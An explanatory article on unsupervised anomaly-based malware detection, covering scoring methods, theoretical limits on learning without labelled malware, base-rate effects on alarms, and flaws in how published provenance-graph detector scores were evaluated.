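# Unsupervised anomaly detection for malware: how well it resists attackers and how far it can be trusted

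## What is an anomaly-based malware detector?

An anomaly-based malware detector is a program that builds a model of normal software, or of normal activity on a computer, and raises an alarm at whatever departs from it. Malware is software written to do harm, for example to steal passwords, encrypt files for ransom or give an outsider control of a machine. Traditional antivirus software looks for traits of malware that analysts have already studied. The main attraction of an anomaly detector is that it can in principle flag an attack nobody has seen before, because it needs no examples of malware.

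The approach assumes that malicious activity looks unusual, which is often but not always true. An attack that stays within the normal range raises no alarm, and attackers can aim for this, a tactic known as mimicry. Harmless software can also stray outside the normal range. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier detector that flagged a benign program for putting a heavy computational load on the machine.

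### Representation, model and threshold

Every anomaly-based malware detector has three parts. The representation turns a program, or a stretch of its activity, into something a computer can compare, usually a list of numbers called features. The model of normal summarises benign items and gives each new item an anomaly score, which rises as the item departs from normal. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

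Suppose a detector's representation of a program has two features, the number of files it writes per minute and the number of network connections it opens per minute. The model is the average of five benign programs, A to E, which is the point (3, 3). A program's score is its straight-line distance from that point. The largest benign score is 2.24, so the threshold is set slightly higher, at 2.5.

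| Program | Files per minute | Connections per minute | Distance from centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (benign) | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | training |
| B (benign) | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | training |
| C (benign) | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | training |
| D (benign) | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | training |
| E (benign) | 4 | 5 | 2.24 | training |
| F (new) | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | passes |
| G (new) | 9 | 11 | 10.00 | alarm |

G might be ransomware or a backup program on its first run, and F might be a password stealer that works slowly. The calculation can't distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones because it measures only distance from five programs. The choice of units also matters. If the first feature counted files per hour, it would far outweigh the second.

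A recent Android detector has the same anatomy. Sung, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Name2Pkg*, use only an app's displayed name and its package name, the internal identifier that often echoes the displayed one. They trained a neural network on 50,184 benign apps to predict the package name, character by character, from the displayed name. For a displayed name $a$ and a package name $p$ of $n$ characters, the score is the average surprise per character:

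$$s(a,p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(p_t \mid p_1,\dots,p_{t-1}, a)$$

The threshold was the score that 95% of a further 6,273 benign apps stayed below. On fresh test data, the false-positive rate (the share of benign items that raise an alarm) was 4.4%, and recall (the share of malicious items that raise an alarm) was 88.5%. A stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate to 1.0% and recall to 65.6%, while a looser one raised them to 9.7% and 96.2%. Changing the threshold reduces either false alarms or misses but increases the other, and no setting eliminates both.

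These figures may partly reflect the age of the apps, because the benign ones date from March to September 2023 and the malware from the following 21 months. Sung and colleagues also kept only apps with names mainly in Latin letters, which removed 66% of their malware. Precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, was 93.4% at the middle setting, but the test set held two malicious apps for every three benign ones, and precision falls as malware becomes rarer. They present the method as a lightweight first filter before closer analysis.

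### Signatures, classifiers and one-class training

A signature is a pattern taken from known malware, such as a string of bytes or a characteristic series of actions. Matching signatures works very well on attacks that analysts have catalogued but poorly on variants of them. According to *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002), slightly varying an attack is enough to get past most signature schemes.

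Supervised classification replaces the handmade pattern with a learned one. Zeraatkar and colleagues recorded processor measurements for 3,700 benign and 3,700 malicious samples, labelled each one, and trained 18 kinds of classifier on 70% of them. One of these, a simple neural network, classified the remaining samples with 82.3% accuracy. Such a classifier learns a boundary between two groups, and is limited by the quality of its examples from each. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) object in *Kitsune* that this closed-world method needs examples of every class of malicious traffic, which nobody can collect in advance. Anomaly detection draws its boundary around the normal data alone and treats everything outside it as suspect.

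Fully unsupervised training uses unlabelled data that may include malware, while one-class training uses only data presumed to be benign. Researchers often call both unsupervised. For example, *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2014) describes a one-class model trained only on clean runs of a web browser and a PDF reader.

There must be some basis for presuming that the training files are benign. Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing (2025), in *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection*, gathered Windows programs with a web crawler and checked them with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. Their detector needs no labelled malware for training, but what it learns as normal still depends on what those engines miss.

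Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, consider data that is certainly clean to be rare in practice, and so treat the two settings as nearly the same problem. They write the training data as a mixture,

$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^{+} + \eta\,P^{-}$$

where $P^{+}$ is the distribution of normal items, $P^{-}$ that of anomalies, and $\eta$ the contamination rate, the share of anomalies present by accident. One-class training amounts to a belief that $\eta$ is close to zero. The larger it really is, the more the learned boundary bends to take in malware.

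### What detectors monitor

System calls are the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another process. They are useful to record because a program can do little damage to the rest of a machine without them.

A provenance graph records how such events are connected. Its nodes are processes, files and network sockets, and each edge is a recorded event, such as a process reading a file, with its type and time. A plain log might show that a program wrote to a system folder, while the graph can also show that an email attachment started the program. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) reports that these graphs can grow to millions of nodes and edges on busy machines, so detectors have to cut them down. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes two systems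 that do this. Unicorn keeps a running summary of the whole graph, and ProvDetector selects suspicious paths through it and looks for outliers among them.

Static file features are extracted from a file without running it. Wijayasiri and colleagues convert a file's raw bytes into a coloured image that keeps nearby bytes close together, and train an image model on benign files. This avoids the danger of executing malware, but the detector can use only the file as stored on disk, not the program's behaviour.

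Hardware performance counters are registers inside the processor that count low-level events, such as failed lookups in fast memory or wrongly predicted branches. Tang and colleagues argue that an attacker can change a file name or a system call far more easily than control these counts precisely. However, a processor can count more than a hundred kinds of event but only a handful at a time, four on the Intel chip that Tang and colleagues used.

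Network detectors analyze traffic statistics rather than the programs that produce the traffic. Kitsune, developed by Mirsky and colleagues, runs on cheap devices such as home routers. It updates its model with each packet during training and then discards the packet.

### How detectors score departures from normal

Ruff and colleagues give the general form of the problem. If $p^{+}(x)$ is the probability density of normal items, the anomalies are the points where that density is low:

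$$A = \{x : p^{+}(x) \le \tau\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a cut-off on density. Anomaly scores are usually higher where density is lower. The method works only if normal items are concentrated in a small region, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. They add that several standard methods implicitly assume anomalies are spread evenly over the rest of the space. That assumption is reasonable for machine faults but less so for malware, because malware authors choose where their programs fall in that space.

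Nobody knows $p^{+}$ for real software, and the families of detector differ in what they put in its place.

**Unseen short sequences.** Early anomaly detectors mostly profiled the habits of users, which are erratic. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead, and their method became the model for much later work. It slides a short window along a record of system calls made in normal use and notes which call follows which, and at what distance. Take this normal record, with a window that looks three calls ahead:

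`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

The database now holds, among other entries, that `open` may have `read` or `getrlimit` directly after it. Suppose a new record differs only in its fourth call, which is `open` instead of `mmap`. Four of its pairs are missing from the database; one of them is `open` directly followed by `open`. For a record of $L$ calls, a look-ahead of $k$ and $m$ mismatches, the score is

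$$s = \frac{m}{k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)} = \frac{4}{3(8-2)} = \frac{4}{18} \approx 22\%$$

Forrest and colleagues built such a database for sendmail, a mail server, from 112 artificial messages that produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database had only about 1,500 entries. Successful intrusions into sendmail and a printing program then scored between 0.3% and 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two mail accounts forwarded messages to each other endlessly, scored 1.8%. The researchers set no threshold, but any single threshold low enough to catch the lowest-scoring intrusion would also have flagged the forwarding loop.

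They acknowledged that the method works only if normal call sequences are consistent over short stretches and an exploit produces some unfamiliar ones, so an intruder who uses someone else's account would probably go unnoticed. What counts as normal also varies by site. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008), a retrospective, reports that only 29% of the distinct sequences in one university's profile of the printing program also appeared in another's. This variation is a problem for anyone who wants to ship a ready-made model, but it also makes the profile harder for an attacker to guess.

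**Distance.** The toy detector above scores an item by its distance from the centre $c$ of the benign data:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - c \rVert$$

A single centre suits data that forms one cluster. Benign software may form several, and the midpoint between, say, web browsers and compilers resembles neither. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by averaging the distance to the $k$ closest benign items, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(k)}$:

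$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(j)} \rVert$$

**One-class support vector machines.** Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed a method that skips the density and looks directly for a region that new normal items will seldom fall outside. It compares a new item with a selection of training items:

$$s(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

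The function $k$ measures similarity, which commonly falls with distance like a bell curve. Training sets the offset $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, which are zero for most training items. An item with a positive score lies outside the region. Before training, the user picks a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1 that caps the share of training items left outside, so $\nu$ roughly sets the false-positive rate.

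Tang and colleagues applied this method to hardware counters. In Internet Explorer, it flagged every stretch of 512,000 instructions in which an exploit was running, with 1.1% false positives. They trained the model only on clean runs, but they used labelled exploit runs to choose which counters to feed it, so the result depends partly on knowledge of the attacks.

**Autoencoder error.** An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training on normal data it should rebuild normal items well and strange ones badly. With $\hat{x}$ for the rebuilt version of an item with $n$ features, Kitsune's basic score is

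$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}$$

Kitsune splits the features among many small autoencoders and passes their errors to a final autoencoder that combines them. In the basic autoencoder scheme that Mirsky and colleagues describe, the threshold is the largest error seen in training, multiplied by a safety factor of at least one. This rule is simple but fragile, because one odd item in the training data can raise the threshold. Another weakness, according to Wijayasiri and colleagues, is that an autoencoder trained on varied data may become so good at rebuilding its input that it rebuilds anomalies well too.

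Current provenance-graph detectors use a closely related score. Bilot and colleagues brought eight of them into one framework and found that they share a design. A neural network is trained on benign activity to predict some part of the graph, such as an event's type, and its prediction error is the anomaly score. The detectors differ more in how they set the threshold. Some use a fixed number, some take a value from held-out validation data, and some cluster the scores and flag the high group. Bilot and colleagues criticise clustering procedures that implicitly assume an attack is present.

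### Basic terms for attacks and change

Evasion means changing a malicious item after the detector is trained so that the detector doesn't flag it. Poisoning means influencing the training data so that the detector learns a distorted version of what is normal. *MirGuard* (2025), a proposed defence for provenance-based detectors, likewise distinguishes manipulation of the provenance graph during training from manipulation during detection.

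A white-box attacker knows the detector's design and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most observe its decisions. Wagner and Soto think it prudent to assume that the attacker is well informed, because the code of any popular detector will leak and an attacker can approximate its database of normal behaviour by studying similar machines.

Concept drift is change over time in benign software or malware that makes a trained model outdated. It can happen without an attacker because people install updates, run new programs and change their working habits. Retraining on recent activity keeps the model current, but it gives anyone who can influence that activity another chance to poison the training data.

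## Why is trust harder to establish without labelled malware?

The developer of a supervised classifier can hold back some labelled malware, run the classifier on it and count the misses. A developer who has only benign data can estimate how often a detector will raise false alarms, but must rely on assumptions about what malware looks like to argue that it will also catch malware.

### Benign data measure only one of the two errors

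Machine-learning researchers study a general version of this problem under the name out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, split the error of a detector $h$ into two parts:

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

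In malware detection, $R^{\text{in}}$ is the false-positive rate, $R^{\text{out}}$ is the share of malware that the detector misses, and $\alpha$ is the share of all items that are malicious. Benign files kept out of training give a good estimate of $R^{\text{in}}$ but no information about $R^{\text{out}}$, and $\alpha$ is usually unknown too.

The toy detector described earlier had a threshold of 2.5. That would leave a wide margin for error if all real malware scored above 8, but if some scored 2.6, a slight change in its behaviour would be enough to evade detection. The developer can't tell from training which case holds, because the five benign training programs are the same in both. A supervised learner has examples of both benign programs and malware, so it can put its boundary in the middle of the gap between them.

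Researchers usually test anomaly detectors on labelled malware after training, and recall figures such as the one for *Name2Pkg* come from these tests. The tests are fair evidence because all of the malware is new to the detector. However, they include only malware that somebody has already caught, and uncaught malware may differ in ways that affect detection. A test is also weaker evidence if developers used the same attacks to design the detector, as Tang and colleagues did when they chose their hardware counters using exploit runs.

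### Unusual behaviour is not always malicious

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examines anomaly detection in network security. A profile of normal activity doesn't show which activity is harmful. An administrator who moves a customer database to a new server at midnight and a thief who copies it may leave almost the same record, though only the administrator had permission. Labels supply some of this missing knowledge because someone has examined and judged each item.

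Some detectors may be doing little more than flagging unfamiliar programs. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* compares learned provenance-graph detectors with an allowlist, a list of the program names and paths seen during training. On three of four public datasets, the allowlist was competitive with the learned detectors at a fixed threshold, though this may partly reflect faults in the datasets. On the fourth, which had the most complete and varied records, a new learned model clearly outperformed the other learned ones. An allowlist flags every newly installed program and misses any attack that uses only familiar ones, so matching its score is weak evidence that a detector recognises malicious behaviour.

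Detectors can even rank malware as less anomalous than benign programs. In *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on benign programs from 2011 to 2013 and tested them on benign and malicious programs from January to July 2014. All but one of the existing methods did worse than random guessing. The programs are now more than a decade old, so the result is weak evidence of how current detectors would rank current malware, but it shows that this failure is possible.

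Li and colleagues found the same pattern in network traffic after training on normal data from 2006 to 2010. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Attacks made up 1% of the test data.

| Method | AUC, 2011–2015 | AUC, 2014–2015 only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 70.8% | 45.0% |
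| One-class support vector machine | 62.6% | 49.6% |
| Autoencoder | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| Li and colleagues' best method on the later data | 73.4% | 62.5% |

Their explanation is that attackers deliberately made their attacks more like normal data. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Normal traffic also changed over those years, and if it moved further from the training data than the attacks did, the autoencoder would score attacks as less anomalous than normal traffic even without any imitation. The scores are still quite informative, since reversing them would give an AUC of 81.4%, but a developer would need labelled attacks to find out that they needed reversing.

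Li and colleagues' own method compares each item with the batch of data it arrives in, and relies on most of the batch being benign. It scored 62.5%, which is modest but still above chance.

### Training can improve while detection gets worse

Training an anomaly detector minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does its training task. For an autoencoder, the loss is the error in rebuilding benign items. Developers hope the model will still do badly on malware as the loss falls, but the training does not optimise for that.

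Suppose an autoencoder's average error midway through training is 0.20 on benign items and 0.60 on malware, and by the end these have fallen to 0.05 and 0.08. The loss has dropped to a quarter of its earlier value, but the malware's error has gone from three times the benign level to 1.6 times. With ordinary variation between items, many malicious items would now fall below the threshold.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* reports that the loss on validation data can keep falling after detection has peaked. For each model, the researchers therefore tested the saved version that best ranked labelled attacks from a validation period. They set the threshold at the highest benign validation score. The models were trained without attack labels, but the decision about when to stop training depended on them. An organisation with no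 recorded attacks would have to choose the stopping point by the loss or by habit.

The loss in supervised training isn't identical to the detection goal either, but a labelled validation set shows when detection starts to decline.

### Low density depends on how the data are represented

Suppose that a detector could learn the density of normal items perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even this would not be enough, because density depends on the choice of features as well as on the programs. If a function $f$ converts a feature $x$ into another feature $z = f(x)$ without losing information, the density changes as follows:

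$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Where $f$ stretches the scale, it spreads the same items more thinly and the density falls. Where $f$ squeezes the scale, the density rises.

The number of files a benign program writes per minute, $x$, might range from 1 to 10 with density $p(x) = 1/(x \ln 10)$. An engineer could record $x$ itself, its logarithm, or the average time between files, $1/x$. Each of these values determines the other two exactly.

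| Feature | Density at 2 files per minute | Density at 8 files per minute | More anomalous program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files per minute, $x$ | 0.217 | 0.054 | the fast one |
| Logarithm, $\log_{10} x$ | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Minutes per file, $1/x$ | 0.869 | 3.474 | the slow one |

The programs haven't changed and all three densities are exactly right, but the fast program is a quarter as common as the slow one by the first measure and four times as common by the last.

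Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of features can give data points almost any densities. For any strictly positive density on a convex region, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change that makes each point's density equal its score. This change needs to alter only one feature. With two or more features, an invertible change can also swap the densities of a normal item and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the data to a familiar shape first, such as a bell curve, therefore doesn't help.

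Labels avoid the problem because they belong to the program, whichever features describe it. If $q$ is the density of malicious items, the ratio of the two densities doesn't depend on the representation:

$$\frac{p_Z(f(x))}{q_Z(f(x))} = \frac{p_X(x)/|f'(x)|}{q_X(x)/|f'(x)|} = \frac{p_X(x)}{q_X(x)}$$

A supervised classifier can in effect learn this ratio from its two labelled groups. An anomaly detector has no sample from $q$, so its developer has to guess what $q$ is. Developers usually assume that anomalies are spread evenly, but what counts as even depends on the set of features.

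Estimating density reliably takes a lot of data when there are many features, as *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) explains, so many detectors score distance instead. But distances also change with the representation, as the choice of units in the toy detector showed.

The proofs cover continuous features and don't apply directly to discrete ones such as system-call sequences. Le Lan and Dinh point out that discrete features involve a similar choice, because someone must decide which items count as the same. A detector that treats every temporary file name as distinct will find far more rare events than one that groups those names together.

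Engineers choose features in which they expect attacks to stand out, and they are often right. But in doing so they build knowledge about malware into the detector without using labels or testing whether their expectation holds. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such assumptions openly.

### More benign data may not be enough

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when a detector could succeed given unlimited normal data. One-class detection is the case where the normal data form a single class. They consider a set of situations, each pairing a distribution of normal items with a distribution of anomalies. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on normal data, approaches the lowest error its class of rules can achieve in each situation.

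If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any class with at least two different rules, because benign programs and malware can overlap in behaviour. Suppose 20% of benign programs and 20% of malware behave identically. The best rule lets these programs pass if malware makes up less than half of the programs the detector will check, and flags them if it makes up more than half. The benign training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same rule and is wrong in one of them.

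Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that learnability requires:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $\inf_h$ is the lowest value any available rule can reach. In the example, the right-hand side is zero because flagging nothing causes no false alarms and flagging everything misses no malware. When half the items are malicious, the left-hand side is at least 10% because no rule can classify both groups of identical programs correctly.

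Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- The class of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated its rules can be.
- For every item, the class contains some rule that flags it.
- There is no upper limit on the number of different items a rule can accept as normal.

An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits when success is measured by AUC, so the difficulty isn't just choosing the threshold. Its practical advice is not to expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

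Detectors built on fully connected neural networks can, however, learn the no-overlap case if the number of possible feature values is finite. This gives limited reassurance, because such a detector could memorise the normal values, like an allowlist, and might need to see nearly all of them first.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that a lack of overlap between normal items and anomalies isn't enough to make detection learnable, even when any detection rule is allowed. But detection becomes learnable if every anomaly is more than a known distance $\tau$ from the region of normal items. The detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training item and flag everything else. The accepted region never includes an anomaly, and with enough data it covers nearly all normal items. Detection can also be learnable without this minimum distance if the densities are sufficiently smooth. Calculating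 in advance how much data is enough also requires a known limit on how widely the normal items spread.

These theorems concern the worst case over many possible situations and don't show that any particular malware detector fails. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between normal data and anomalies. Such a gap is plausible when the normal images show cats and the anomalies show lorries, but malware authors have a reason to close it. For malware, the gap therefore needs testing against people who are trying to close it.

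### Rare attacks make most alarms false

Even a detector with excellent error rates can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and malicious share $\alpha$, precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha r}{\alpha r + (1-\alpha)f}$$

Suppose a detector examines a million events, of which ten are malicious, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Perfect recall would add only one more true alarm. Lowering the false-positive rate makes far more difference:

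| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The table is generous, because a stricter threshold would normally lower recall as well.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. If a detector caught every malicious record and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson cited research on industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. The published false-positive rates for anomaly detectors were at least ten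 times too high for this scenario, although they came from a single study.

Axelsson also acknowledged that the attack rate was an assumption and that the result depends heavily on what counts as one event. If the ten malicious events in the example above all belong to one break-in, a single true alarm may be enough to uncover it. Software that groups related alarms can also reduce the number an analyst has to read.

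The same arithmetic applies to supervised detectors, but a developer with labelled malware can raise the threshold until false alarms are tolerable and then measure how much recall is left. With only benign data, a developer can see the false alarms disappear but can't tell how many malware detections have been lost as well.

### Labels help less than they seem to

Supervised learning also has more defences against attack. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviewed 86 papers on attacks against unsupervised models and found a noticeable lack of defences apart from differential privacy, which protects the people whose records are in the training data but does little for detection. Some defences from supervised learning did not carry over. Adversarial training, for example, trains a classifier on altered malware that is still labelled as malware,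 but a one-class detector's training data contains no malware to alter. The review also covers image generators and clustering methods, so it shows where research was lacking in 2023 but can't establish how well malware detectors resist attack.

However, supervised detectors also fail on malware that differs from their training examples. *LAMDA* (2025) tested four common kinds of classifier on Android apps spanning many years. All did well on apps from the training period and much worse on later ones, but their false-positive rates stayed low and stable, so a company that monitored only false alarms would have missed the decline. *McNdroid* (2026) reports a similar drop for models trained on apps from 2013, though the decline wasn't steady from year to year, and *CITADEL* (2025) finds substantial losses in every earlier method it compares without retraining. Deliberate changes by attackers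 do even more damage. In *REPLICANT* (2026), attackers with full knowledge of ordinary classifiers evaded them 99.9% of the time.

A good score on labelled data can also give false assurance, because it measures performance on past malware. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a classifier on three months of Windows files and tested it on each later month. Its AUC never fell below 99.86%, but the threshold meant to give a 0.1% false-positive rate gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the classifier caught between 70% and 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% for known families.

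A classifier's confidence in individual decisions may also be an unreliable guide. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) examines Android malware classifiers that abstain when unsure, and finds that the usual performance measures can conflict with measures of how reliable that confidence remains over time.

In the Windows test, monthly retraining with fresh labels restored much of the lost performance. Recall stayed between 96% and 99.5%, and the false-positive rate was at most 0.19% in every month but one. Developers can retrain an anomaly detector every month more easily because it needs no labels, but they still need some labelled attacks to find out whether the new version detects more than the old one.

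## How far can published detection scores be believed?

Many papers on provenance-graph detectors report near-perfect detection. In 2025 and 2026, three research groups re-ran published systems and found that the scores often depended on the methods used to count hits, choose models and set thresholds. The scores are therefore a poor guide to performance even when no attacker is trying to evade the detector.

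Most of this research uses recordings of monitored computers on which DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, staged attacks. Each dataset discussed below, such as CADETS or THEIA, records one of these computers. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) re-implemented eight leading detectors, identified nine shortcomings and concluded that the detectors were not viable in practice.

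### Which alarms count as correct

To score a detector, researchers need a list of the nodes that took part in the attack. In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) describe manually checking the recordings against DARPA's written accounts. They found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier studies had labelled thousands. Some of those studies had labelled everything within two steps of a known malicious node, while others had labelled everything descended from one, including the normal activity of a hijacked program.

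In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) measured how the scores of ThreaTrace, a malware detector, change with the list of malicious nodes and the counting rule. They kept the alarms fixed. ThreaTrace's released version flags 994 of 357,173 nodes on CADETS. Under strict counting, an alarm is correct only if the flagged node is itself on the list. Under neighbourhood credit, a listed node that the detector missed counts as detected if it is within two steps of a listed node that the detector caught, and a false alarm within two steps of any listed node is ignored.

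| List of malicious nodes | Precision, strict counting | Precision, neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's own (12,852 nodes) | 7 / 994 = 0.7% | 12,847 / 13,690 = 93.8% |
| Orthrus's (46 nodes) | 9 / 994 = 0.9% | 26 / 704 = 3.7% |

Orthrus is a detector from Bilot and Pasquier's group, and the group made its list by checking manually. The 93.8% figure counts 12,840 nodes as detected even though ThreaTrace never flagged them, and it leaves out 144 of the 987 false alarms. Precision in the usual sense is below 1% with either list.

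Scores also depend on which list of malicious nodes is used. ThreaTrace's own list covers 3.6% of all nodes, so random alarms would be correct about five times as often as the detector's alarms. By Orthrus's list, the same detector's alarms are correct 70 times as often as random ones would be. The precision of another detector, MAGIC, falls from 94.4% to less than 0.1% when only the list changes.

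The rationale for neighbourhood credit is reasonable, since an analyst who investigates an alarm close to an attack may find the attack. But much harmless activity is also close to attacks. Moon and colleagues examined the false alarms of Velox, a simple detector developed by Bilot and colleagues. On CADETS, 79% of these false alarms were within two steps of a malicious node, but so were 82% of similar benign nodes that raised no alarm. On THEIA, the figures were 85% and 71%.

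### Attack detection precision

Because one good alarm can be enough to uncover a whole attack, Bilot and colleagues introduced attack detection precision (ADP), which rewards a detector for finding at least one node from every attack with few false alarms. Let $c(p)$ be the largest share of attacks that the detector finds at any threshold where its precision is $p$. ADP is the area under this curve:

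$$\text{ADP} = \int_0^1 c(p)\,dp$$

In practice a detector reaches only certain levels of precision, and the calculation joins them with straight lines.

Suppose a recording contains two attacks, A and B. The highest-scoring node belongs to A, the next two are benign, the fourth belongs to B, and the thousands after it are benign.

| Nodes flagged | Precision | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 of 2 |
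| 2 | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 of 2 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 of 2 |

The detector finds both attacks at almost every precision up to 50%. The curve then slopes down to one half at 100% precision, so ADP is about $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.875$. If the first node from attack B came 1,000th instead of fourth, ADP would be about 0.5.

A detector with a middling ADP can therefore rank an attack too low for any analyst to reach. Moon and colleagues found an Orthrus model with an ADP of 0.501 in which one attack did not appear until position 6,754 in the ranking. ADP can also be higher for the less useful detector. On the CLEARSCOPE dataset, the detector Kairos had a slightly higher average ADP than Orthrus (0.154 against 0.120), but all ten trained Orthrus models found every attack within their top 100 nodes, compared with four of five Kairos models.

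ADP ranks the whole test period at once, whereas an analyst receives alarms as they happen. Moon and colleagues replayed a later THEIA recording in two-hour blocks and limited the system to ten alarms in any 24 hours. False alarms used up the limit first, so the system discarded both correct alarms. With a limit of twenty, it kept them. On a later CADETS recording, a limit of ten was enough to catch both attacks.

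### Choosing a model with the test answers

Developers train a neural network by running it through the same data many times, and they save a version after some of the passes. Choosing the version that does best on the test data inflates the score, because a developer can't know in advance which version will do best against future attacks.

Moon and colleagues inspected the released code of nine detectors and found that four used test labels directly:

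- Orthrus and Velox chose the saved version with the best test result.
- ThreaTrace kept retraining until its recall on the test data passed 80% and its precision passed 70%.
- MAGIC took its threshold from labelled test results, although its paper describes a threshold based on benign data.

Four others showed no such use, and Kairos used fixed cut-offs of unknown origin. PIDSMaker, the shared framework that Bilot and colleagues built for comparing detectors, chose the version of each system by its ADP on the test data.

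To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained 40 Orthrus models and 40 Velox models on each of two datasets and saved seven versions of each model. The table gives the average ADP under three ways of choosing a version.

| Detector and dataset | Best on the test labels | Stage that suited the other 39 models | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
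| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Using the test labels to choose a version of each model raised ADP by 0.16 to 0.33. Most of that gain came from picking whichever version happened to do well on this particular test. If some earlier stage of training were better for every model, the stage that worked best for the other 39 models should have kept most of the gain, but it kept little or none (middle column).

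The effect was smaller elsewhere. Across 30 combinations of detector, settings and dataset, the final version had a lower average ADP in 26, but the median drop was only 0.032. Many of these detectors scored close to zero in both versions.

### The threshold depends on the amount of benign data

Velox and several other detectors raise an alarm when a score exceeds the highest score among benign validation items. The size of the validation set therefore determines the false-positive rate, so the rule is less cautious than it looks.

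Let $S_1,\dots,S_N$ be the validation scores and $S_{N+1}$ the score of a new benign item. Assume that no two scores are equal and that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that putting them in a different order wouldn't change their joint probability. Each of the $N+1$ items is then equally likely to have the highest score, so

$$P\big(S_{N+1} > \max(S_1,\dots,S_N)\big) = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

The expected number of false alarms among $M$ benign test items is $M/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of validation items. With 50,000 benign test items, that is 50 false alarms for 999 validation items and 500 for 99. This number doesn't depend on the quality of the detector, so a detector that scored every item at random would be expected to raise just as many.

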